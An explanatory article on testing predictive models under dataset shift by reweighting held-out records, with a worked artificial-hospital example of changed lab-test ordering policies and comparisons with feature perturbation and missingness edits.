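# Simulating dataset shift by reweighting held-out data

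## The problem of testing a model on conditions it has not met

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a patient or customer to predict something not yet observed, such as whether the patient has sepsis or the customer is about to cancel. Developers usually test the model on held-out data, which are labelled records kept out of training and used only to score the finished model. The score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more records of the same kind. But people may use the model in another hospital or market, or in the same place two years later, where the records are somewhat different. Dataset shift is this difference between the distribution of the data on which developers tested a model and that of the data on which people use it.

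Reweighting lets a tester study dataset shift without collecting new data. The tester leaves every held-out record unchanged and adjusts only how much each one counts. For instance, to imitate a hospital where doctors order fewer blood tests, the tester gives more weight to untested patients and less to tested ones, then recomputes the model's error.

### What a single held-out score leaves out

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies, all from before December 2023, that built models to predict when an intensive care patient would deteriorate. Only 84 (14.7%) had tested the model at a hospital that contributed nothing to its development. The usual measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.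 AUROC fell by 0.037 on average at the new hospital, but the change varied widely between models. One lost 0.391, another gained 0.140, and about half lost more than 0.05, so the average is of little use to a hospital that has to decide about one particular model.

Newer models also vary from place to place. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, a US health-records company. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites. When each site's alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%. Differences in sepsis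 rates do not fully explain this variation, because the site with the lowest share had the second-highest sepsis rate. The first version of the model had performed much worse in external tests than in Epic's own. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reported a pooled AUROC of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported an interval of 0.76 to 0.83.

Hospitals differ in what their staff do as well as in their patients, and models pick up the staff's behaviour too. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with whether the patient survived the next three years, whatever the result. Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, found the same kind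 of signal at a Korean hospital, where lactate readings were missing for more than 80% of the patients who stayed stable and about 7% of those who deteriorated. When they took a model that used only age and vital signs and added whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, its AUROC rose modestly, from 0.831 to 0.849. Doctors order lactate when they are worried, so a model that relies on the order depends on doctors continuing to worry about the same kinds of patients. At a hospital that measures lactate in everyone on admission, the order carries no information.

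Testing a model on data from many places only partly solves the problem, for two reasons given by Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. First, two hospitals differ in many ways, and if nobody can characterise the differences, a bad score at the second hospital supports only limited conclusions about a third. Second, collecting datasets that differ in one chosen respect is expensive and sometimes impossible. Their example is lending, where no one can ethically force customers to spend differently to test a loan model. In practice, test data is also less varied than the number of studies suggests. Of the 84 externally tested models that Rockenschaub and colleagues found, 83.3% used one or both of the same two public US datasets. It is also impossible to collect records produced under a testing guideline that no hospital has adopted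 yet.

### Distributions, factors and policies

X denotes the features of a record (the model's inputs), Y its label (the correct answer) and f(X) the model's prediction. A loss ℓ(f(X), Y) measures how bad the prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and label. An environment is one possible joint distribution, and the source distribution is the one that the held-out data came from. A tester wants to know the expected loss E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] in some environment, but the unweighted average loss over held-out records estimates it only for the source distribution.

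Any joint distribution splits into a product of conditional distributions. Subbaswamy and colleagues sort the variables into three groups: circumstances Z, a variable W that someone or something sets in the light of those circumstances, and everything else, V. Then

P(Z, W, V) = P(Z) · P(W | Z) · P(V | W, Z).

The middle factor is the policy. If W is a test order and Z is the patient's age and history, P(W | Z) is the probability that a doctor orders the test for a patient of that age and history. The policy need not be a written rule, and may result from habit, money or a shortage of laboratory staff. Changing the policy means replacing P(W | Z) with a new conditional distribution Q(W | Z) and leaving the other two factors unchanged. The mix of patients stays the same, and so does the distribution of outcomes for a given decision in given circumstances.

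A joint distribution can be factored mathematically in any order, but a causal graph helps identify a useful one. The graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from A to B if forcing A to a different value would change the probabilities of B, other things equal. Conditioning each variable on its direct causes yields factors that correspond to separate processes in the world, and one process can plausibly change while the others stay the same. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, show how a careless choice of factors goes wrong. Suppose doctors consider both age and illness when deciding whether to order a test. Someone evaluating a model changes the probability of ordering the test given illness alone, while holding fixed the distribution of age given illness and whether the test was ordered. This changes the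 age distribution of the patients, which no real change in testing could do.

### Covariate shift, label shift and a change of policy

Covariate shift and label shift are two simple kinds of dataset shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of features P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and applied to an older population. A person with given features is as likely to be ill as before. In label shift, the frequency of the labels P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common in one hospital's district than in another's but causes the same symptoms in both.

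A change of policy is generally neither covariate shift nor label shift. Say a hospital starts ordering a blood test for nearly everyone who looks unwell, where it used to test only a few. The model's features include whether the test was ordered, so P(X) changes. P(Y | X) changes too, because an untested patient used to be an ordinary patient and is now probably a healthy one. That rules out covariate shift. Sick patients also have test results more often than before, so P(X | Y) changes, which rules out label shift. A single change in the hospital has altered several distributions in the records. Butler and colleagues call such combinations joint shifts and consider them "more common than not in healthcare". They object that the standard names don't identify the cause of a shift. A change in P(Y | X) may come from a changed mechanism, a hidden variable or a change in who gets into the data,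 and each calls for a different response.

Subbaswamy and colleagues searched for the environment in which a real diagnostic model performed worst, first letting all the features shift together (covariate shift) and then letting only the ordering of tests shift. Patients' ages changed markedly in the first search but not in the second. A tester who wanted to know about test ordering but used a covariate-shift tool would therefore have learned largely about age.

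### Known targets and hypothetical environments

Reweighting serves two tasks that are easy to confuse, since the arithmetic is much the same.

A tester may want to estimate how well a model is performing in a known target, using labelled source records and unlabelled records from the place where the model is now running. This need comes up constantly because labels arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loan defaults, which come to light months after the lending decision. The usual approach weights the source records until their features match the target's. But unlabelled records can reveal only the target's P(X), not its P(Y | X). Without some assumption about the kind of shift, meaningful prediction of the target's labels "is not feasible" (Tasche, 2026, *Factorizable joint shift revisited*).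 Methods continue to improve within their assumptions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which matches a few well-chosen averages instead of the whole distribution, reports estimates of target error 30–70% better than those of earlier methods.

Reweighting can do worse than assuming no change when its assumption fails, as Leest and colleagues showed with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. They shifted the data in two ways that both lowered recorded activity, and estimated the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms). When the service had more of the less active users, reweighting was off by 0.01, against 0.12 for assuming no change. When a simulated database fault had zeroed the activity of half the users, reweighting was off by 0.16, against 0.09 for assuming no change. The users with false zeros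 were no more likely to leave than before, but reweighting treated them as people who had stopped listening. Correcting for covariate shift also barely helped with the real hospital data in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, where models from one site mostly did worse at another. This suggests that more than the mix of features differed between sites.

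The other task is to estimate a model's error in a hypothetical environment from which there are no data, such as one where doctors test half as many healthy patients, or test everyone. The evaluator specifies this target instead of inferring it, by changing the testing policy and keeping everything else as in the source. Thams and colleagues make the same distinction between their method, which needs only source data, and methods that need unlabelled records from the target. It remains uncertain whether anyone would adopt such a policy, whether the other factors would stay the same (a causal question), and whether the held-out data contain enough records of the kind that the new policy would make common.

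Simulating dataset shift means testing a model under hypothetical conditions. *PhysioTRACE* (2026), a recent set of stress tests for models of physiological signals, does this by weighting one set of held-out recordings to represent three environments. The link between a recording's label and its provenance (where it came from) is the same as in training in the first environment, absent in the second, and reversed in the third. The overall frequency of each label and each provenance is the same in all three. Since the recordings, labels and model are also the same, a drop in AUROC from the first environment to the third measures how much the model relies on provenance.

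### The laboratory-test example

Thams and colleagues illustrate their method with a small artificial hospital that is simple enough to work out by hand. Half the patients are sick (Y = 1) and half are healthy (Y = 0). Doctors order a laboratory test (O = 1) for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. These percentages come from log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), of +1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy. The test result L follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +0.5 in the sick and −0.5 in the healthy. The test is rather weak because the two groups' results overlap a great deal. If no test was ordered, L is recorded as 0, which is a placeholder.

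In the causal graph, illness (Y) affects both the test order (O) and the result (L), and the order determines whether there is a result. The factorisation is P(Y) · P(O | Y) · P(L | O, Y), where P(O | Y) is the policy. Doctors cannot see Y, so the policy's dependence on Y stands in for the symptoms and suspicions that lead them to test the sick more often.

The classifier receives O and L and has to predict Y. Among untested patients, 27% are sick, so its best guess for all of them is healthy. For tested patients it combines two pieces of evidence. The order alone puts the log-odds of illness at log(0.731 / 0.269) = 1. The result then adds the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities,

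½(L + 0.5)² − ½(L − 0.5)² = L,

so the total is 1 + L, and the classifier calls a tested patient sick whenever L exceeds −1. The doctor's decision to test therefore counts for as much as a result of +1. Even a result of −0.5, exactly average for a healthy person, leads to a verdict of sick.

Its error depends on which of the four kinds of patient it is classifying. It misclassifies a healthy tested patient when L is above −1, which is half a standard deviation below the healthy mean. Under the normal distribution, this happens with probability 0.691. It misclassifies a sick tested patient when L is below −1, which is one and a half standard deviations below the sick mean and has probability 0.067. It classifies every untested patient as healthy, so its error is 0 for those who are healthy and 1 for those who are sick.

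| Patients | Share of all patients | Error within the group | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tested | 0.1345 | 0.6915 | 0.0930 |
| Healthy, untested | 0.3655 | 0 | 0 |
| Sick, tested | 0.3655 | 0.0668 | 0.0244 |
| Sick, untested | 0.1345 | 1 | 0.1345 |
| All | 1 | | 0.2519 |

The overall error is 25.2%, in line with the 75% accuracy that Thams and colleagues report. More than half of this error comes from sick patients whom nobody tested.

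The third column of the table depends on the classifier and on how the test behaves in sick and healthy patients, but not on how often doctors order the test. The testing policy affects only the shares in the second column, and 25.2% is the error for a hospital with those shares. If doctors instead tossed a coin to decide whether to test each patient, half of the untested would be sick rather than 27%, and the classifier would still call all of them healthy.

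## How weights turn held-out data into a new environment

In the artificial hospital, a tester could find the error under any new testing policy by replacing the shares in the table's second column. This is rarely possible with real held-out data, because the records may have hundreds of features and nobody knows how common each combination is. The tester can instead weight each record to get the same effect, and computing the weights requires only a small part of the distribution.

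### Replacing one factor

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, used such weights to study the system that places advertisements on Bing's results pages. They wanted to estimate from the system's logs how many clicks it would have received if it had scored the advertisements differently. They wrote the joint distribution of everything that happens on a page as a product of nine factors, including the distributions of the user's query, the advertisers' bids, the scores and the clicks. Then they replaced the factor for the scores and kept the other eight unchanged, a step they call Markov factor replacement.

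The same step works for any policy. When Q(W | Z) replaces P(W | Z), the model's expected loss is the sum over all possible records of the loss ℓ times the record's new probability (an integral if the variables are continuous):

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ ℓ · P(Z) · Q(W | Z) · P(V | W, Z).

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(W | Z) leaves the sum as it was, but allows a different grouping:

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ ℓ · [Q(W | Z) / P(W | Z)] · P(Z) · P(W | Z) · P(V | W, Z).

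The last three factors are the source distribution. The expression is therefore an average over the source distribution of the loss times a ratio:

E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[w · ℓ], with w = Q(W | Z) / P(W | Z).

The ratio w is the importance weight. Held-out records come from the source distribution, so the average of w · ℓ over them estimates the loss in an unobserved environment. Dividing the new joint distribution by the old one gives the same weight, since P(Z) and P(V | W, Z) appear in both and cancel. Reweighting requires overlap between the two policies. If the new policy produces a kind of record that the old policy never produced, the held-out data contains no such records to reweight.

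Because the other factors cancel, the tester has to know only the factor that changes. Simulating a new rule for ordering X-rays requires a model of who gets an X-ray, but not a model of what X-rays look like in sick and healthy people, which would be far harder to build. The derivation treats ℓ as a number attached to each record, so the tester doesn't need to know how the predictive model works or, as Thams and colleagues point out, even have access to it. A hospital that bought a model it couldn't inspect could do the whole calculation from a spreadsheet of past predictions, outcomes, test orders and the circumstances of each order.

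If two policies change at once, the weight is the product of their ratios. For a decision that doctors make repeatedly, such as whether to repeat a blood test each morning, the weight is the product of the daily ratios.

In one of the Bing experiments, the old policy was known exactly. The engineers had multiplied the thresholds that an advertisement must clear for a prominent position by a random number, drawn separately for each page from a distribution they had chosen. To simulate another distribution of multipliers, they weighted each page by the new probability density of its multiplier divided by the old one. In a hospital, the probability that a doctor orders a lactate test for a feverish 70-year-old isn't recorded anywhere, so the denominator usually has to be estimated from data.

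### The procedure

1. Choose the variable W whose policy will change, and the circumstances Z to which the policy responds.
2. Obtain the old policy P(W | Z) from documentation, or estimate it.
3. State the new policy Q(W | Z).
4. For each held-out record, compute Q(W | Z) / P(W | Z) at the values of W and Z that the record actually has.
5. Divide the weights by their sum.
6. Recompute the metric, counting each record by its weight.

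Z can contain variables that are not inputs to the model. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) applies this to models that predict an outcome which later treatment may alter, such as heart disease in people who may go on to take statins. The policy in that case is the probability of treatment given a person's history. The history has to include whatever affects both treatment and outcome, although the model may use only a handful of measurements that are easily obtained in a clinic. Z can even contain the label, as it does in the artificial hospital, because held-out records are labelled. The new policy may also depend on something that the old one ignored, such as age, but it cannot depend on a consequence of W, such as the result of a test when W is the decision to order that test.

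#### Estimating the old policy

If Z takes only a few values, the tester can estimate P(W | Z) by counting the share of patients in each group whom doctors tested. Otherwise the tester fits a classifier that predicts W from Z. This classifier is separate from the model under test, and its most important property is calibration, meaning that doctors tested about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a probability of 30%. Ranking patients correctly is not enough, because the estimated probability goes into the denominator of the weight. Suppose doctors test 2% of patients of some kind, the classifier estimates 1%, and the new policy tests half of them. Each tested patient should then get a weight of 25, but the error of one percentage point doubles it to 50.

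van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, propose a repair for this. They take the classifier's probabilities and fit a step function that maps them to corrected ones without ever reversing their order, using a measure of fit designed for inverse weights. The correction improved estimates of the average effect of a treatment. That is a different use from testing a model, but the denominators are the same.

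The tester should also avoid fitting the classifier on the records that it will weight. A flexible classifier partly memorises its training records, so it assigns too high a probability to whatever the doctors did, and the resulting weights are too small. The error is largest for surprising decisions, which may be the ones that the new policy would make common. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, in which the tester splits the data into, say, five folds and computes the weights in each fold with a classifier fitted on the other four.

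There is a cheap check on the result. At any fixed Z, the average weight under the old policy is

Σ P(W | Z) · Q(W | Z) / P(W | Z) = Σ Q(W | Z) = 1,

where the sum runs over the possible values of W. The weights should therefore average about 1 among women, among patients over 70, and in any other large group defined by Z. If they average 1.4 in one of these groups, the estimated policy is wrong there, and the reweighted data will contain too many such people.

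Boyer and colleagues also give an alternative that avoids dividing by the old policy's probabilities. The tester fits a model that predicts the loss for given circumstances under each possible decision, then averages the predictions using the new policy's probabilities. This method requires the model of the loss to be correct, whereas weighting requires a correct model of the policy. Boyer and colleagues suggest weighting where more is known about how people make the decision, or where the outcome is very rare. When the new policy treats everyone alike, they combine the two methods into a "doubly robust" estimator, which converges to the right answer if either model is correct. They left to later work the doubly robust estimators for AUROC, calibration, and policies that assign treatment with some probability.

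### Weighting accuracy, calibration and AUROC

The weighted error rate is Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the 0-or-1 loss on record i. Dividing by Σ wᵢ is step 5. In theory the weights average 1, so dividing by the number of records would give the same result. But in a finite sample they average something like 0.97 or 1.04, and dividing by the number of records would give a weighted accuracy and a weighted error rate that don't add up to 100%.

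When a metric covers only some of the records, the tester divides by the total weight of those records. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (the 2025 chest X-ray study) calculates weighted specificity as the total weight of the healthy patients whom the model classifies as healthy, divided by the total weight of all healthy patients. To check calibration, the tester groups records with similar predictions and compares the weighted average prediction in each group with the weighted share of records that have the label.

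AUROC is less straightforward, because it compares two records at a time and so is not an average over single records. A pair made up of one sick and one healthy patient, drawn independently, becomes more or less likely by the product of the two patients' weights. The weighted AUROC is therefore

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ · 1[f(Xᵢ) > f(Xⱼ)] / (Σᵢ wᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼ),

where i runs over the sick patients, j over the healthy ones, and the bracket is 1 if the model ranks the sick patient higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The chest X-ray study also estimates AUROC from weighted pairs. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) reweights the two classes separately in data from a randomised trial, to find what a model's AUROC would have been if nobody had intervened.

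Weighting can noticeably change an AUROC even when the model stays the same. In *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a logistic regression that predicted diabetes from age and body-mass index had an AUROC of 0.743 on 5,752 survey participants. The AUROC rose to 0.775 when each pair of one participant with diabetes and one without was weighted in inverse proportion to their chances of selection for the survey. The unweighted figure describes the people in the sample, while the weighted figure describes the population the survey was meant to represent.

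### Two changes to the testing policy

In the artificial hospital, doctors test 26.9% of healthy patients and 73.1% of sick ones, or 50% of patients overall.

Suppose first that doctors become more willing to test, and the log-odds of a test rise by 1 for every patient. The log-odds go from −1 to 0 for healthy patients and from 1 to 2 for sick patients, so the new probabilities of a test are 50% and 88.1%. A healthy patient gets the weight 0.5 / 0.269 = 1.859 if tested and 0.5 / 0.731 = 0.684 if not. A sick patient gets 0.881 / 0.731 = 1.205 if tested and 0.119 / 0.269 = 0.443 if not.

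If doctors instead toss a coin to decide whether to test each patient, the weights for healthy patients stay the same, because half of them still get a test. For sick patients, the weights are 0.5 / 0.731 = 0.684 if tested and 0.5 / 0.269 = 1.859 if not.

Multiplying each group's old contribution to the error by its weight gives the new contribution.

| Patients | Old contribution to error | Weight, log-odds + 1 | New contribution | Weight, coin toss | New contribution |
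|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tested | 0.0930 | 1.859 | 0.1729 | 1.859 | 0.1729 |
| Healthy, untested | 0 | 0.684 | 0 | 0.684 | 0 |
| Sick, tested | 0.0244 | 1.205 | 0.0294 | 0.684 | 0.0167 |
| Sick, untested | 0.1345 | 0.443 | 0.0596 | 1.859 | 0.2500 |
| All | 0.2519 | | 0.2619 | | 0.4396 |

The first change raises the overall testing rate from 50% to 69%, but the error rises only from 25.2% to 26.2%. The second leaves the overall rate at 50%, but the error rises to 44.0%. A hospital that monitored only the number of tests would therefore miss the change that does more damage. The error depends on the conditional rates, that is, on how often doctors test sick patients and how often they test healthy ones. In both new environments they test half of the healthy patients, which adds 17.3 percentage points to the error. The difference comes from the untested sick patients, all of whom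 the classifier labels healthy. They make up 12% of the sick in the first environment and 50% in the second.

Other metrics do not always change in the same direction as the error rate. If the classifier ranks patients by its estimated log-odds of illness, which are 1 + L for a tested patient and −1 for an untested one, its AUROC is 0.784 in the source distribution. Weighting the pairs of sick and healthy patients gives an AUROC of 0.806 after the first change and 0.580 after the second. So the first change makes the classifier slightly worse at deciding who is sick but slightly better at ranking patients. The ranking improves because more patients have a test result, and fewer sick patients are ranked at the bottom for lack of one. The decisions get worse because the classifier still adds 1 to the log-odds of every tested patient. Half of the healthy patients now get tests, so being tested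 should add only log(0.881 / 0.5) = 0.57, and the cut-off for the test result should have moved from −1 to −0.57.

The same problem appears in the classifier's calibration. The classifier gives every untested patient a 27% probability of being sick. After weighting, 19% of untested patients are sick in the first environment and 50% in the second. The classifier therefore overstates their risk in the first environment and badly understates it in the second, which the error rate alone would not reveal.

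### Drawing a new dataset

Some analyses cannot use weights. Much statistical software expects a plain table of records, and many tests rely on a quantity computed from the whole sample that has no obvious weighted form. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, solve this by drawing a smaller dataset from the original one. From n held-out records they draw m, never the same one twice, so that the probability of drawing a particular collection is proportional to the product of its members' weights. When one policy changes, the weight is again the new conditional probability divided by the old. (The paper's introduction prints this ratio upside down, but the formal definitions have it the right way up.)

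The tester can then treat the m records as if they came from the new environment and apply any test or metric to them. For example, the tester could compare the AUROCs of two models, or test whether the outcome still depends on age under a policy that does not use age.

They require distinct records because some tests are sensitive to duplicates. An extreme example is a test of whether any exact value has a positive probability of occurring. In continuous data, no value should, but a few repeated records would make it look as if some values did.

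If the sampler draws distinct records, m must be small. Otherwise the records with high weights run out, and the sampler has to take ones that the new policy would rarely produce. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large n, a test run on the resample has the same false-positive rate and power as on real data from the new environment, provided that the weights have a finite variance and m grows more slowly than the square root of n. They also show that a limit of this kind is unavoidable without further assumptions, because for any resampling scheme in which m grows as a higher power of n than ½, there are distributions and tests for which the resampled test almost always rejects a true hypothesis.

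When the weights are estimated, the guarantee still holds, but only if the tester estimates them on separate records and the estimates improve fast enough as the data grow. The guarantee may also require an even smaller m.

The rule concerns growth rates, so strictly it doesn't determine m for any particular dataset, but it suggests a resample of about 100 from 10,000 records. A resample that small discards most of the data, often needlessly. In a simulation with 10,000 records, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% kept to that rate for values of m moderately above 100, and departed from it only as m grew much larger. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore suggest increasing m step by step, checking each time whether W still follows the new policy given Z in the resampled data, and stopping when it no longer does.

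If no weight can exceed a known ceiling M, the tester can use a simpler method that doesn't have the square-root limit. The tester goes through the records once and keeps each with probability w / M. The remaining records are independent draws from the new environment, so any test that is valid for ordinary data is valid for them at any sample size. In the artificial hospital, the ceiling for the first change is 1.859. The tester would keep every healthy patient who had a test, 65% of the sick who had one, 37% of the healthy who had none and 24% of the sick who had none. This leaves about 5,400 of 10,000 records.

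## Reweighting records compared with changing their feature values

In feature perturbation, a tester edits the records instead of weighting them, for instance by deleting test results or sharpening images, and then runs the model on the edited records. This is easy to do and is the correct method for some kinds of change, but using it to simulate a policy change can produce records of patients who could not exist.

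### Replaying and reweighting

Bottou and colleagues distinguish between replaying data and reweighting it. Someone who tests a new image classifier by running it on stored, labelled images and averaging the losses is replaying the data. This works because the tester can compute every effect of changing the classifier. The classifier turns each image into a predicted label, and the loss function turns that label into a number. In general, replaying requires knowing every mechanism on every causal path from the change to the measured quantity.

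Replaying fails for medical treatment, for example. Suppose a trial assigned kidney stone patients to treatment A or B by coin toss, and a doctor wants to know what the success rate would have been if 80% of them had received A. Replaying would require knowing how each patient would have fared under the other treatment, which nobody can know. Reweighting needs only the two success rates observed in the trial, and adds 0.8 times the rate for A to 0.2 times the rate for B.

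Feature perturbation is a form of replaying. The tester sets a feature to a new value and computes forward, so if that feature affects others, the tester must supply their new values too. Reweighting avoids this because it uses whole records from people who actually had the new value. But it requires overlap and a model of the old policy, whereas replaying requires neither and can simulate a situation that no record contains.

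### Cancelling a test and adding one

Suppose doctors in the artificial hospital become more reluctant to test, and the log-odds of a test fall by 1 for every patient. Doctors now test 11.9% of healthy patients instead of 26.9%, and 50% of sick patients instead of 73.1%. To imitate this by editing, the tester keeps the tests of a random 44% of tested healthy patients and 68% of tested sick patients. For the rest, the tester sets the order to "no" and the result to the placeholder 0. Each edited record is exactly what the hospital would have stored if the doctor had never ordered the test. The classifier's error is 30.8% whether the tester edits the records or reweights them.

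For cancelled tests, blanking is often more convenient than reweighting. If doctors had tested every patient with chest pain, there would be no untested patients with chest pain to give more weight to, but an evaluator could still delete those patients' results. Deleting a random third of all results also doesn't require an estimate of the old testing policy.

Deleting a test result to simulate an untested patient requires assuming that the test itself did not affect the patient. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) calls this the assumption of no direct effect. It is reasonable for most blood tests but not for invasive heart imaging, which can cause bleeding or infection. Deletion also misleads if the result led doctors to a treatment that saved the patient. The record then shows an untested patient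 who survived, when without the test that patient might have died. Reweighting avoids this error because it uses outcomes from patients who were not tested.

Adding a test is much harder to imitate by editing, because nobody measured the result. If the tester changes the order to "yes" and leaves the result at 0, the classifier labels every edited patient "sick", because it does so for any tested patient with a result above −1. Imitating the earlier rise of 1 in the log-odds this way gives an error of 29.3%, while weighting gives the correct figure of 26.2%.

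Randomly shuffling a feature's column, a common way to measure how much a model relies on that feature, has the same fault. Shuffling the test orders makes them independent of illness, as they would be if doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to test. But half of the patients now marked as tested have no result, and half of those marked as untested have one. If the classifier ignores results that come without an order, its error is 49.1%, against 44.0% for a real coin toss. Moving each order together with its result removes the impossible records but gives patients other people's results, so the test carries no information about illness and the error is 50%.

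The tester could instead fill in a result drawn from tested patients who are otherwise similar. This would work perfectly in the artificial hospital, where the result depends only on illness. In a real hospital, the tester needs a model of what the test would have found in people whom doctors chose not to test, and replaying always requires this kind of mechanism. von Kleist and colleagues show that the common shortcut of filling in the average result gives biased estimates.

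### Blanking and weighting the same records

Many new policies would order more tests for some patients and fewer for others. Von Kleist and colleagues study an extreme case, in which software decides after each step what to order next. The hospital wants to use its old records to estimate beforehand how many wrong diagnoses to expect.

If a patient could have had two tests but received only the second, weighting alone can use the record only to represent a patient for whom the new policy also orders just the second test. A method that starts from fully measured patients can't use the record at all. Blanking the second test's result lets the record also represent a patient who gets neither test. In general, a record can represent any patient who receives no tests beyond those in the record. So von Kleist and colleagues run the new policy on each record, block any order for a test that the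 record lacks, and then use weights to correct for the blocking.

This weakens the overlap condition. Doctors must sometimes have given similar patients all the tests that the new policy orders, but they may have ordered others too. The weights are still essential, because some earlier studies blocked unavailable tests without any correction, and in experiments on synthetic data this did not converge to the right answer. The combination of blanking and weighting needed the fewest records to evaluate a policy that ordered each test with probability ½, but it had no advantage for a policy that ordered every test, because there was nothing to blank. The same method applies to a second hospital if the tester knows how its doctors order tests.

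### Changes in how data are recorded

Sometimes record-keeping changes while the patients and their doctors' decisions stay the same. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. According to public-health data, the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and the provider did not know. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise sharply without any change in patients' health.

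A tester can simulate worse record-keeping by deleting vaccination marks at random, but not by reweighting records. Suppose 80% of adults are vaccinated and the tester wants to simulate a provider that records vaccination for only 30% of all adults. Giving less weight to adults with the mark lowers the recorded rate, but the share of unmarked adults who are vaccinated stays at 66%. Worse record-keeping would leave more vaccinated adults unmarked and raise that share to 71%. Deleting the mark from a random 26% of those who have it reproduces this effect.

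Zhou and colleagues derive a general formula for this fraction, 1 − q_t / q_s, where q_s and q_t are the shares of records with the mark in the source and the target. The formula uses only the recorded shares, so the tester doesn't need the true vaccination rate, but it assumes that marks go missing at random. If the target has a larger share of marked records than the source, the fraction is negative and the tester would have to add marks instead of deleting them. That requires knowing which of the unmarked people were vaccinated, just as adding a laboratory test requires a result that nobody has.

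They used the edited records to retrain models rather than to test them, and the assumptions failed on real data. The data covered about 3,000 intensive care patients from each of two hospitals. A linear model trained at one hospital and used at the other predicted death within 48 hours with an AUROC of 0.593 in one direction and 0.576 in the other. Retraining on records with values deleted lowered these AUROCs to 0.555 and 0.511. Some features were more complete at the first hospital and others at the second, and the hospitals probably also had different patients and different reasons for missing data.

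### Population changes and faults at the same time

A live system often has changes in its users and faults in its data at the same time. Leest and colleagues separate the two, and in their music-streaming example they compared weighting with optimal transport. Optimal transport matches each live record to a labelled source record and assumes that feature values have changed but each record has kept its label. Its errors were small after a failed database join and large when the service had more inactive users, while weighting showed the opposite pattern.

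| Change | Error of assuming no change | Error of weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened, both methods did worse than assuming nothing had changed. The feature values alone aren't enough to tell which change occurred, so Leest and colleagues use information that data pipelines commonly log, such as whether a join succeeded or how old a stored summary was when the model used it.

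They first reproduce the fault on the labelled source records. If the logs show that age is missing from 60% of live records, they remove age from the source records at the same rate and let the pipeline fill the gaps as it does in production. Then they weight the source records to match the live population, using only features the fault did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the edited records and compute the weighted score. Unlike pure weighting, this requires access to the model, because its predictions on the unedited records no longer apply.

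The evaluation used the twelve public datasets of the TableShift benchmark, each of which has two populations, such as different regions, and varied how much of each population was in the source and live data. It also used three datasets that changed over time: the streaming service (Churn), trip durations (Trip) and loan defaults (Default). The experiments injected missing values, stale data and inconsistent transformations, and tested linear models, boosted trees and small neural networks. The table gives some of the mean errors in estimating each model's performance, in hundredths.

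| Dataset and metric | Fault | No change assumed | Weighting on all features | Editing only | Editing and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, F1 | Missing values | 4.81 | 3.99 | 3.95 | **2.63** |
| Churn, F1 | Missing values | 11.21 | 9.87 | 10.23 | **6.84** |
| Churn, F1 | Stale data | 11.37 | 16.96 | 11.57 | **8.46** |
| Churn, AUROC | Stale data | 14.51 | **6.43** | 14.59 | 6.55 |
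| Trip, mean absolute error | Missing values | 3.82 | 3.58 | 1.42 | **1.18** |
| Default, accuracy | Missing values | 6.71 | 1.80 | 5.60 | **1.46** |
| Default, F1 | Missing values | **2.90** | 3.45 | 3.08 | 3.39 |
| Default, F1 | Inconsistent transformations | 3.33 | 3.48 | **3.18** | 3.41 |

The combined method was best in most comparisons, including many not in the table. It was slightly worse than ordinary weighting at estimating the churn models' AUROC under stale data. It was the best method for estimating the loan models' accuracy, but for their F1 score it did worse than assuming no change, under both kinds of fault. So even a correct division between editing and weighting does not guarantee a better estimate of every metric.

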